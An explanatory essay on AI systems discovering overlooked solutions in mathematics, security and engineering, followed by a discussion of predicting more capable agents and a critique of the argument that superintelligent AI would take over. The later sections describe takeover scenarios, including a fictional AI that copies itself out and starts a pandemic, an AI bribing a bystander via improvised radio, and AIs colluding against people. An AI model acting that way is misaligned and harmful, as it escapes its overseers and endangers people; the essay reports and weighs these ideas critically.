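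Timothy Gowers suggested measuring the difficulty of a proof by the hints an expert would need to find it. If the shortest sufficient set of hints takes k yes-or-no choices to specify, and the expert then needs time t to finish, the difficulty is roughly 2^k + t. Ten choices give about a thousand possible sets of hints, and 30 give about a billion. Gowers guessed that this proof needed fairly few hints, such as "look for a counterexample" and "generalise the best known construction". A patient searcher who knows the literature could try many such short sets.

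### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is about formulas that turn a few numbers into the same number of new ones by adding and multiplying. Mathematicians wanted to know when they could work back from the outputs to the inputs. The Jacobian determinant, calculated from the formulas, measures how much they stretch space around each point. Where it is not zero, two different points that are close enough together have different outputs. The conjecture said that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, any two different points have different outputs, however far apart they are.

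On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture he had found with the company's model Claude Fable. It is a map with three inputs, x, y and z, and its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all have the same output. One of its three formulas is 2x − 3x²y − x³z. At the second point this gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0, and it also gives 0 at the other two. Anyone who knows school algebra can check the other two formulas in a few minutes. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the whole example with proof-checking software in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the day of the announcement.

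The formulas were much harder to find than to check. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, thought brute force was very unlikely to have found them. About 1,300 coefficients of the determinant had to cancel to zero, and each of the three formulas has only 120 adjustable coefficients.

By the next day mathematicians had an explanation that uses mostly old algebra. The cubic (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) is the product of a linear expression and a quadratic one in three ways, depending on which bracket stands alone. The operation "multiply a linear expression by a quadratic one" therefore gives the same output for three different inputs. As long as the linear expression's root differs from the quadratic's two roots, a small change cannot turn one of these inputs into another. The operation involves five coefficients, and the hard part is reducing them to three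 so that the remaining inputs still form ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao could show by calculation that one choice works but had no completely satisfying geometric reason for it.

Mathematicians understood polynomial multiplication well but had not seen that it could settle this question. According to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Μαθηματικά και τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report on a *Guardian* article, Geordie Williamson of the University of Sydney said the example showed that mathematicians had been approaching the problem in the wrong way. The discovery was still a joint one, since another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, prompted the question and Alpöge worked on it with the model over a weekend.

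### Hundreds of other problems

AI systems have now solved too many problems for the two famous cases to be flukes. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025.

Gowers was relieved to learn that the unit distance result was a disproof, because he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. The later results suggest that AI systems are not especially good at finding counterexamples. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the results people found over the past decade.

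A release by OpenAI on 6 October 2026 had almost the same proportion of counterexamples. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company gave a model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them, and that 21% of these results were counterexamples. OpenAI described 63% of the 372 as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. Within days, it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing on average.

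The release also shows that a method's inventor can fall far short of foreseeing its uses. Roman Sauer, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), had a favourite trick, which was to replace one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. He had already applied it in unexpected places. The model used it to solve two more problems, which Sauer thought "could not be farther apart".

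Some of these successes are better explained by how little attention people had given the problems than by the AI systems' ability. Litt pointed out that people choose a few questions and try to understand them deeply, while AI systems go through whole lists and solve what they can. Many of the listed problems had probably never been seriously attempted by anyone with the right knowledge. Some had already been solved. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on Bloom's website changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, in some cases because people had rediscovered a solution that was years old. Lack of attention is a weaker explanation for the unit distance problem, which, according to Noga Alon, every mathematician in the field had thought about.

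### Proofs that people accepted before they understood them

People do not always understand an AI system's result as quickly as they understood the first two. In the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge chose the approach and Claude supplied key steps. They wrote the proof in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which software can check every logical step. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that Alpöge admitted he did not yet fully understand the parts Claude had worked out.

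Tao said mathematicians had learned "almost nothing mathematically" from the proof, according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*. This may be temporary. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that people soon cut the proof to 300,000 lines and then to 76,000, and that some leading mathematicians were beginning to follow it.

Recent progress on Hadamard matrices is harder to learn from. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Williamson contrasted the Jacobian example with a big advance on these grids that came a month later and didn't show how it was reached. Such a grid is easy to check but very hard to find. One problem in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, a set of open problems whose solutions a program can check, is to find a grid with 668 rows. A computer can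 check one in a moment by comparing 222,778 pairs of rows, but there are 2^446,224 ways to fill in the grid.

Some people think AI systems have already used methods that no person would have considered. In November 2026 Claude proved Valiant's conjecture, a 1979 statement about the limits of efficient calculation. Amnon Shashua, who runs an AI company working on similar problems, said in Globes' *Approaching super-intelligence* that a human mathematician would never have thought of the tools Claude chose. His claim is hard to test because nobody can see what people would have tried in another fifty years. Wood's view of the unit distance proof suggests that experts can have the same reaction to a result they would have found themselves if someone had pointed them in the right direction.

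### Flaws in software and the factoring records

A security flaw lets outsiders use a program in a way its developers did not intend. AI systems have found many flaws in code that people had reviewed for years. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked at the rise in reported flaws in 2026. For cURL, a tool for transferring data, and OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic, most of the additional reports credited AI. Both projects date from 1998, and many programmers have read their code.

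For Firefox and Microsoft's products, however, reports that credited AI made up only a small part of the rise. The most serious categories of flaw also grew more slowly than the rest, and databases of flaws that attackers are known to have used grew much more slowly than databases of known flaws. AI systems have therefore found many flaws that people overlooked, but fewer of them mattered than the raw count suggests. Defenders still have to repair any flaws that are found, and *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here* (Mogull, 2026) described a point at which AI finds unknown flaws faster than people can fix them.

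The factoring records of September 2026 came from a new use of old programs. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product is so hard that some encryption relies on the difficulty. Since 2020, the record for a standard series of test numbers had been 829 binary digits. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026) reports that Eric Lu of Cognition reached 862 digits on 3 September with the company's AI agent, Devin. Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 with Claude 16 days later. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors and used otherwise idle machines. Programmers could have done the same work earlier, but it would have taken a lot of skilled labour for little reward.

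### Uses for physical objects

AI systems have done less well at finding uses for household objects, at least in tests of older models. *CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) tests this using a database of about 4,000 everyday objects. The database has more than 150,000 entries, which list each object's parts, their properties and what someone could do with them. For example, a key has a rigid, sharp tip, so it can open a sealed box.

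The researchers worked backwards from such entries to write 14,000 problems in which the usual tool is missing, and gave them to ten language models. The models often chose a plausible object but could not say which part of it would do the job or why. Scores fell by more than 60% when the answer had to include the right part. The models did worst on rare uses. Larger models did better at first, but the gains soon levelled off. OpenAI's GPT-5 models, which reason well, found fewer new uses than Qwen3-32B, a smaller model that anyone can download.

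In a preliminary study, Qian and colleagues told one small model to break each tool into parts and list their properties before answering. McCaffrey's similar technique helped people solve many more puzzles, but the instruction barely helped the model. The feasibility of its solutions rose from 3.44 to 3.52 on a scale from 1 to 5, and they became no more creative. McCaffrey's volunteers already knew how wax, string and steel behave, and Qian's team suspects that the models lacked this kind of knowledge in a form they could recombine.

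These results do not show the limits of what AI can do. The models tested are at least a generation older than the best ones of late 2026. A language model also helped write the database, so a model could lose points for a sensible use that the database left out.

In 2023 Mika Koivisto and Simone Grassini gave the alternative uses test to three chatbots and 256 people, asking for uses of a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. The chatbots' ideas were more creative on average, though the best human ideas matched or beat theirs. In 2025 Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett found that answers from different language models resemble one another more than answers from different people do. A hundred people may therefore think of more different uses than a hundred chatbots, even if each chatbot is more creative than the average person.

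### Designs that engineers struggle to explain

Computer programs have also designed physical devices that work for reasons engineers find hard to follow. In an early case from 1996, which used no modern AI, the British researcher Adrian Thompson used a program that imitates natural selection to design a circuit on a reconfigurable chip that could tell two tones apart. The circuit worked, but it failed if he disabled certain parts that had no wired connection to the rest, and it worked less well when he moved it to another area of the same chip. It apparently relied on physical effects that chip designers normally try to avoid.

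Engineers at Princeton University reported in 2024 that an AI system could design parts of wireless chips in minutes. The metal patterns it designed looked random, but chips made from them performed very well. Kaushik Sengupta, who led the work, said people could not really understand the patterns. He also said the system produced some designs that did not work, so engineers still had to correct it.

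Physicists have had more success in explaining such designs. In 2025 Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari published designs for gravitational-wave detectors, which use lasers to measure tiny distortions of space. Their software searched a huge range of arrangements of mirrors and lasers, and in simulations many of its designs were more sensitive than the best human plans. One added a kilometres-long ring for the light to travel round. After months of work, the physicists connected the ring with a theory for reducing noise that Russian physicists had proposed decades earlier but nobody had put into practice. Nobody has built these detectors, so the evidence for them depends on the simulations being accurate.

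### Which grade of failure?

The table sorts these findings by what people needed before they accepted them.

| Finding | What people needed | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance construction | A few pages that rely on known theorems | Overlooked |
| Jacobian counterexample | A short calculation | Overlooked |
| Software flaws and factoring records | Running a program or multiplying two numbers | Overlooked |
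| Gravitational-wave detector with an extra ring | Months of analysis and a neglected theory | Closest to disbelieved |
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | A computer check, with understanding still incomplete | Accepted before understood |
| Princeton's chips | Measurements, with no full explanation | Accepted before understood |

Most of the clear cases are overlooked uses. The last two rows do not fit the three grades well, because a reliable check let people accept a result they could not explain. Without Lean, mathematicians would probably have dismissed a 17-million-line proof as not worth reading. None of the findings is clearly beyond human understanding. The Riemann proof seemed as if it might be in November, but within weeks people had cut it to less than 1/200 of its length.

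### From proofs to experiments

When ideas are easy to check, a search can succeed even if most of them are wrong. About nine in ten of the problems given to OpenAI's model led to no published result, and those attempts used some of the company's computing time. Suppose an AI system proposes 4,000 new uses for existing drugs and 9% of them would work. Testing them all would find 360 that work, but a hospital that can afford only 40 trials, chosen at random from the list, would find three or four. If the system could rank its ideas well enough for half of the top 40 to work, the same number of trials would find 20. In medicine, then, how well the system ranks its ideas matters far more than how many it proposes.

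Easy checking also helps improve the systems themselves. Developers can let a model attempt millions of mathematical problems and reward it whenever a program confirms the answer, which they cannot do with drug trials that take years.

Even in mathematics, Lean confirms only that a proof establishes the statement someone typed in, which may differ from the one they intended. The Tom's Guide article *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* describes a public website where agents sometimes gave valid proofs of problems that people had stated wrongly. A simulator can mislead in the same way if it leaves out something that matters in the real device.

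Defector predicts that AI will have more trouble in fields further from pure deduction, because only an experiment can decide between several consistent theories. Theoretical computer science, which is purely deductive like mathematics, had a run of major AI results in the same autumn as mathematics did. Results in physics were more mixed, and one OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) without getting a realistic quantum theory of gravity. But ideas can be easy to check even in a field that involves physical objects. Engineers know the laws that govern lasers and radio waves well enough to simulate most designs, so a program can search for chip and detector designs almost as it searches for proofs.

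A solved problem may also be far from practical use. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical implication of any of the October results, but had no doubt that people who understood the new ideas would find some valuable uses for them.

The mathematical results are therefore good evidence about uses that depend on known facts and can be tested on a computer. They suggest that a great many such uses remain undiscovered in the published literature, including uses for methods experts know well. They are much weaker evidence about uses that depend on facts nobody has yet observed, as Marsilid's use against depression once did.

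## What can be predicted about an agent more capable than oneself?

OpenAI's researchers could not have predicted how their model would settle the unit distance problem, because anyone who knew that would already have had the disproof. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge met the same difficulty when he tried to write a story about a person with greatly amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, telling him that nobody else could write it either. An author who calls a character cleverer than any human still has to think of the clever things the character does. In his 1993 essay *Technological Singularity*, Vinge wrote that authors who tried to work out what technology would do had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future".

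AI researchers later made this point more precise with an argument about exact predictions. If a weaker chess player could predict exactly where a stronger one would move in any position, the weaker player could play just as well by making those moves. So a weaker player cannot predict all of a stronger player's moves. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) traces the name "Vingean principle" to a 2013 paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff.

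Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* restricts the argument to domains too complicated for perfect play, which excludes tic-tac-toe. A reader of that page objected that a person could predict a chess computer's moves by carrying out every step of its program on paper. This is true, but the method would be very slow. IBM's computer Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person who needed a minute for each would take about 380 years to reproduce one second of its play. The principle is therefore about what someone can predict in a reasonable time without a machine. With a machine, a person can run a second copy of a chess program and often predict its moves without understanding them.

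The argument also applies only when an agent's advantage lies in choosing what to do. In chess, anyone who knows the right move can make it. But a patient who has read about an operation may be able to predict the surgeon's next cut without being able to make it. Agents whose advantage lies in their equipment are often easy to predict too. For example, someone who doesn't own a crane still knows what a builder will do with one.

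### An unclear move and a clear result

Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5 in 1997, according to the lecture slides *Chess and Informatics*. Its programmers were much weaker players than Kasparov and could not have predicted its moves. But they knew it would try to win, because they had written the rules it used to compare positions. This is an example of Vingean uncertainty, which means being unsure what a more capable agent will do but fairly sure that it will reach its goal.

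A person can predict the result of a game while knowing very little about which moves a stronger opponent will make. Imagine a beginner who, before each of Deep Blue's turns, writes down a probability for every legal move. At the start of a game there are 20, and a beginner with no idea which to expect could give each of them 5%. Suppose a second opponent picks its moves at random using the beginner's probabilities. The beginner assigns the same probabilities to both opponents' moves at every turn, but should expect to lose to Deep Blue and has a reasonable chance against the random player.

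The two expectations are compatible because the beginner can't work out where each move leads. A surprising move by the random player is probably a blunder, but one by Deep Blue probably has an advantage that the beginner missed. Likewise, if a very good chemist orders an ingredient that seems pointless, an observer should suspect that they have overlooked a use for it before suspecting that the chemist is wasting money.

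Yudkowsky raised a related puzzle in *Belief in Intelligence*. He was too weak a chess player to tell Kasparov from an ordinary grandmaster by their moves, and would have guessed the same move for either of them in any position. Anyone could still test his belief that Kasparov was the better player, because it implied that Kasparov would win most of the games between the two grandmasters.

### What a rating can tell the weaker player

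Chess players measure differences in strength with a rating system named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If one player's rating is D points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score in a game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. For a lead of 400 points, 10^(−1) is 0.1, so the expected score is 1/1.1, or 0.91. For a lead of 800 points, 10^(−2) is 0.01, and the expected score is 0.99. A score of 0.91 over 100 games could mean 91 wins and nine losses, or 82 wins and 18 draws.

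In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal used ratings to estimate their own chances as one in 500 against a master rated 2,200 and one in 24,000 against Magnus Carlsen, then rated 2,853. These figures imply that titotal's rating was about 1,100. The program Stockfish 14 has an estimated rating of 3,549, which is 696 points above Carlsen's, so Carlsen could expect a little under two points from 100 games against it. Such estimates are crude when the gap is very large, and titotal pointed out that the real odds against Carlsen would depend more on whether he was drunk than on the ratings.

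The formula does not include the position on the board. A player who learns that their opponent is rated 800 points higher can be almost certain of losing, but knows no more than before about the opponent's next move.

D also has to be estimated from games already played. Deep Blue scored 58% against Kasparov, which corresponds to a lead of about 60 points, but six games are too few to show which of them was stronger. Kasparov had won their previous match in 1996. Predicting the strength of a future opponent is even harder. In 1968 the chess player David Levy bet two AI researchers that no computer would defeat him within ten years, and he won. Nobody has a record of results from which to calculate a rating for inventing technologies, so the formula can't be applied there.

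A stronger player may still judge some positions less well than a weaker one. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes a position in which White has extra pieces but can't use them to make progress, while Black can safely move the king back and forth forever. A person can see that the game is a draw, but Stockfish evaluates the position as winning for White until its search gets close enough to the point where the game would end under the rule limiting play to 50 moves without progress.

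### Proofs that exact prediction is impossible

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, gave a short proof, based on Vinge's argument, that people cannot accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence. If a person could predict them, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as smart. This would contradict the definition of a superintelligence as smarter than any person.

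If the proof works, it rules out only predictions that are always exactly right. It doesn't limit how often a single prediction can succeed. For example, someone who can predict each of a player's moves with 90% accuracy has only about a 1.5% chance (0.9^40) of getting all the moves right in a 40-move game. Yampolskiy accepts that people can do better than chance. He concludes that completely safe AI is impossible, but that people can make AI safer because they can predict some of what it will do.

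Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Rice published in 1953. It shows that no procedure can take any computer program and always decide correctly whether the program will behave in a certain way, such as printing the number 7. The proof uses Turing's result that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will finish:

1. Take any program P, and write a new program that runs P without printing anything and then prints 7.
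2. The new program prints 7 if P finishes, and otherwise never prints anything.
3. A procedure that could always tell whether a program prints 7 could therefore always tell whether a program finishes, which Turing showed to be impossible.

The theorem rules out a single method that works for every program. Anyone can see what a one-line program that prints 7 will do. Engineers also prove facts about much longer programs when a fault could kill people, and Soares and Fallenstein give the example of using formal logic to check autopilot software. A designer who wants predictable behaviour can choose to build only programs that somebody can analyse, just as an architect can keep to shapes whose strength engineers can calculate.

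Developers of large AI models have not done this. They train a model by automatically adjusting billions of numbers, and nobody can read its behaviour from those numbers. This is a serious practical obstacle to prediction, but it comes from how people build these systems, not from Rice's theorem.

The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can find its result faster than by going through all its steps. His standard examples are cellular automata, which are rows or grids of cells that change colour according to the colours of their neighbours. Some follow very simple rules but produce patterns that nobody knows how to predict without running the automaton.

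People can still predict an irreducible process by running a copy of it on a faster computer, which will reach the result before the original does. They may also not need every detail. Yampolskiy quotes work by Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, who found that some irreducible processes become predictable when described more coarsely. They built simpler automata that reproduced the large-scale behaviour of the originals without the small-scale details. Similarly, people can predict that an ice cube will melt in a glass of water without being able to follow every molecule.

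How well a copy predicts the original depends on whether both receive the same information. A bank can run a trading program on last year's prices and see exactly what the program would have done, but it can't see what the program will do with next year's prices because it doesn't know what those prices will be. The same would be true of a very simple program.

### What stays predictable

A person who cannot predict a more capable agent's actions may still predict the outcome, but only if they know what the agent is trying to do. In one variant of chess, a player wins by losing all their pieces. The moves of a strong program for that game would be as hard to predict as Deep Blue's, and anyone who thought it was playing ordinary chess would wrongly predict the outcome of nearly every game.

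The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Yampolskiy quotes, argued that superintelligent machines could make the distant future easier to predict. If people create such machines and influence their values, someone who can guess those values can guess what the world will come to look like. This works only if the machines have the values people meant to give them and the goal is fairly specific. "Make the world better" would rule out very few outcomes, because people disagree about what would be better.

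People can predict some of an agent's intermediate steps without knowing its final goal. Soares and Fallenstein note that an agent can achieve nearly any goal better with more resources. Arbital's contributors imagine people finding a huge alien machine with metal pipes and superconducting cables. The finders could tell from these parts that somebody had designed the machine to move materials and electricity efficiently, even if they didn't know what the electricity was for.

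Such predictions need less knowledge of the agent's goal, but they still need some. A chess program usually protects its queen because a queen helps it win. In losing chess, where a player wins by losing all their pieces, the queen is one more piece to get rid of. Even in ordinary chess, a strong player will give up the queen when that wins the game, and weaker players are least likely to expect those moves. More resources also don't help an agent that already has enough. A program whose only goal is to play tic-tac-toe perfectly would gain nothing from a bigger computer.

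The rules of a domain also set limits that hold for every agent. A bishop that starts on a white square will never stand on a black one, however good the player is. The second law of thermodynamics limits how well a heat pump can work. If it is 0°C outside and 20°C inside, no heat pump can deliver more than about 15 units of heat for each unit of electricity. Good ones today deliver three or four, so a more capable engineer could improve them a great deal within that limit. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* suggests that people understand the physics of energy so well that they will probably have at least considered whatever a superintelligence builds to supply it.

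These limits are reliable only if the rules cover everything the agent can do. Arbital describes a tic-tac-toe program that can only draw against a competent person unless it finds a way to use its circuits as a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch the person in the face. The example is fanciful, but a much simpler program did something similar. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a program that imitates natural selection to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. As Soares and Fallenstein describe, the program instead produced a circuit that used the tracks on its circuit board as a radio to pick up and amplify signals from nearby computers. The program could not have found this solution in a simulation that contained only the parts the researchers thought relevant. It was far less capable than the researchers in almost every way,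 so its success shows that their picture of the domain was incomplete.

### Would people recognise the strategy if they saw it?

Vinge's argument implies only that a more capable agent will do things that others did not predict. Under strong uncontainability, people would not expect the agent's strategy to work even after seeing it. The tenth-century householder with a blueprint of an air conditioner is in this position. Arbital's contributors, whom Yampolskiy quotes at length, give arguments on both sides.

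One argument that a more capable agent might find methods people haven't foreseen is that some domains, such as human psychology, are complicated and only partly understood. People have often been surprised to learn what could influence them, so there are probably ways to influence them that they don't know about.

The other main argument is historical. People in the tenth century could not have recognised many twentieth-century solutions, and every generation since could have wrongly thought it had found the true laws of nature. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the present generation were the first to be right.

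The case against strong uncontainability rests on domains that people understand. Chemists can be confident that nobody will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents, because that would require reducing the number of protons in each nucleus from 82 to 79, and chemical reactions rearrange the electrons of atoms without changing their nuclei. The prediction has to specify the means. A prediction that lead could never become gold would have been wrong, because physicists at the European laboratory CERN have turned tiny amounts of lead into gold by knocking protons out of the nuclei.

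The apparent absence of aliens is also weak evidence against undiscovered physics that would allow travel faster than light. With such travel, visitors could have reached Earth from much further away, so it would be harder to explain why nobody has seen any. This argument fails if there are no aliens.

Clarke's imaginary physicist of 1890 would also have said that his domain was well understood. But physicists in 1890 had a warning that something was missing, because they couldn't explain how the Sun had shone for as long as geologists thought the Earth had existed. Physicists today have unexplained observations too, such as the extra gravity they attribute to dark matter, but none of these seems to affect how molecules behave in a laboratory. The laws of chemistry also follow from a deeper and very well tested theory, quantum mechanics, which nobody had in 1890. So the argument from known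 laws is stronger for chemistry now than it was for energy then.

People can know all the laws of a domain and still not know what those laws allow. The rules of chess fit on a page, but a beginner who knows them may have no idea why a master gives up a queen. The beginner could understand the move by seeing the moves that follow, without learning any new rules. Similarly, people might at first reject the designs that a more capable agent produces in a well-understood domain, but somebody should in principle be able to convince them by calculation.

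### Centuries and minds

The historical argument compares different centuries, but it is usually used to draw conclusions about agents of different intelligence. The air conditioner is evidence of what people can do with more knowledge and better equipment, not of what a more intelligent agent could do with the same knowledge.

A cleverer agent might gain the knowledge too. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that machine minds could think at least 10,000 times faster than people. At that speed, a thousand years of thought would take about five weeks. But if people had spent a tenth of those thousand years waiting for experiments that faster thinking cannot shorten, the same progress would still take about a century. The gap between centuries can therefore stand in for a gap between minds only to the extent that people needed the time for thinking.

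The examples are also selected. Somebody from the tenth century would be astonished by an air conditioner but would recognise thick walls, shutters and window awnings, which people still use to cool their houses. Estimating how often a more capable agent's solutions would seem unbelievable would require a sample of later solutions that included the ordinary ones. The historical record does support the weaker conclusion that people have often felt sure they knew what was possible and been wrong, so feeling sure is not sufficient grounds for claiming to know the limits of an unfamiliar domain.

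### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the best-known use of this reasoning in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would pursue goals of its own and kill everyone in the process.

The book begins by separating "easy calls" about the future from "hard calls". Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* quotes its lottery example, in which nobody can predict which numbers a person will pick or which will come up, but anyone can predict that the person will not win the jackpot. The book's online supplement applies this distinction to AI under the question *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* Yudkowsky and Soares can't predict the moves of Stockfish 17, but they can easily predict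 that it would beat them. Similarly, they expect that as an AI that steers the real world gets smarter, its route will become harder to predict and its destination easier.

It is easy to predict that a lottery ticket will lose because the rules fix the odds, and that Stockfish will beat a person because it has done so in a great many games. There is no comparable record for superintelligence. Predicting that people would lose to one also requires separate evidence that the AI would be able to defeat them and that it would have a goal that gave it a reason to. Vingean uncertainty supports only the first claim, and only if the AI's advantage is large enough in the domains that matter.

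The argument for how large an AI's advantage over humans would be rests partly on differences between centuries. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes a comparison of the conflict to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. The modern soldiers would certainly win, but they are no cleverer than the cavalrymen. If they arrived in 1825 with only their knowledge, they would need a long time and a lot of help to build a single tank. The comparison shows the advantage of having better weapons, and it applies to an AI only once the AI has had the chance to build some.

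The supplement offers nanotechnology as an example of what such an AI might build. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a scientist in 1850 would have struggled to guess the next century's inventions, but they think people can still reason about some technologies in advance. They start from living things. Algae are solar-powered factories a few thousandths of a millimetre across that can double in number in less than a day, so machines of this kind are clearly possible.

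They then argue that intelligent designers could do much better than evolution, because natural selection mostly accumulates small changes that are each immediately useful. If a design needs five genes and each is carried by a tenth of the population, only one individual in 100,000 will have all five, whereas an engineer can put the five parts together directly. The nerve that controls a giraffe's larynx runs down its neck and back up again, about 15 feet, because it evolved from a short, direct nerve in fish and evolution could not redesign it from scratch.

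Yudkowsky and Soares's most detailed example is an artificial red blood cell that Robert Freitas designed on paper in 1998. It is a diamond or corundum container a thousandth of a millimetre across, filled with gas at 1,000 times atmospheric pressure. Freitas calculated that it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural cells, enough for a person to hold their breath for about four hours. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that his exact design may well not work. They use it to estimate how far biology is from the physical limits, and argue that an engineer needs only one working route to a technology, even if a thousand others fail.

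*Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* says that the exact technologies at the end of the book's fictional takeover story are speculative, but that it is easier to predict that a superintelligence's technology would come close to what physics permits. It also says that the book's argument does not depend on nanotechnology. In the story, an AI named Sable steals a copy of itself and starts a pandemic before it invents microscopic factories.

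### "It would find a way"

When critics dispute one of the proposed means, a defender can always reply that a superintelligence would find another. This reply is reasonable in chess, where a player who shows that Stockfish cannot win with a particular attack should still expect to lose. Anyone who doubts this can play Stockfish and find out within an hour, but no one could directly confirm that a superintelligence would find a way to defeat humanity until it had done so.

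Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make a related complaint about the book. They want the theory to make predictions about earlier and weaker systems that could turn out to be wrong, and say it would be unreasonable to demand evidence from an existing superintelligence. They are criticizing the claim that AI systems will have alien motives, not the claim that a superintelligence would find a way to win. The same standard is easier to meet for the second claim, because people can give weaker systems goals that experts consider out of reach and record how often the systems succeed. The mathematical results of 2026 were partly tests of this kind, and AI systems did well, but mathematics does not require anyone to build anything or overcome an opponent.

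The argument that one success is enough depends on how likely each route is to work. If there are 1,000 independent routes and each has one chance in 1,000 of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. If each has one chance in 100,000, that chance falls to 1%. The routes could also all fail together if they share an obstacle, such as the difficulty of working in secret.

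Some critics have examined particular routes, such as Yudkowsky's suggestion that an AI could kill people with microscopic machines made of diamond-like material. A computational physicist wrote about it in the 2023 post *diamondoid bacteria nanobots*. The post follows a research group that Freitas and Ralph Merkle started in the early 2000s, which hoped to sell tiny factories by 2030. Almost all its members worked on theory. The one experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, gave up on diamond after ten months because it is extremely hard to image the individual atoms on a diamond surface. The physicist guessed that factories of Drexler's kind were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all.

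Part of this criticism is now out of date. The physicist wrote that placing a single pair of carbon atoms on a surface had been too hard, but researchers in Ottawa have since done it with a success rate above 90%. They used silicon, which avoided the obstacle that had stopped Moriarty's team, but they are still very far from building a factory. *grey goo is unlikely* lists further problems for self-copying machines. For example, the machines could not print parts by melting material, because large temperature differences don't last at that scale, and machines made mainly of rare elements would soon run out of them.

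Readers of the 2023 post disagreed about what to conclude if a proposed means turns out not to work. One imagined a passenger, Alice, who repeatedly says a ship will sink because its boilers will explode. When an expert shows that the boilers are fine, she says the ship will hit a sandbar instead. Alice may be right, the reader argued, but people should now trust her prediction somewhat less. Another reply was that the real prediction was sabotage by somebody very resourceful, and the boilers were only an example.

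Both have a point, and how much the prediction should change depends on how much it relied on that one route. Suppose there are ten independent ways to sink the ship, each with a 5% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 40%, and ruling one out lowers it to 37%. The estimate should fall further if the boilers were the saboteur's best chance, or if the error suggests that Alice is too optimistic about sabotage in general. Asterisk's *More Was Possible* adds that the details matter in practice because different stories about how an AI might take over call for different research and policies.

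Other critics doubt that chess is a good model. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* points out that both chess players can see the whole board, the rules are simple enough for a computer to look many moves ahead, and the two sides start with equal forces, so a small difference in skill can decide the game. An AI that tried to take power would start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies. The physicists and mathematicians who helped the Allies win the Second World War were very clever, but they did not end up in charge, because only governments could supply the uranium plants and listening stations.

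Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* traces this problem to Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world, which combines understanding with the power to act. A superintelligence is then powerful by definition, but we can't assume that a machine excellent at solving problems is a superintelligence.

A weak chess player can also run another copy of Stockfish and play whatever it recommends, an option that the comparison with Stockfish leaves out. The ratings are then equal, and the expected score is a half. Understanding AI concludes that the relevant contest is between the best AI and people advised by the second-best AI. If the second-best were 100 rating points behind, the best would have an expected score of 0.64, which is an advantage but not enough to predict the winner with confidence. Kraus reports a reply from Yudkowsky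 and Soares that people would not know how to keep any of these systems on their side, and that the systems might cooperate with one another instead. A chess player doesn't have this worry, because Stockfish recommends the best move it can find for whichever side is using it.

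## What limits the uses a more capable agent can find?

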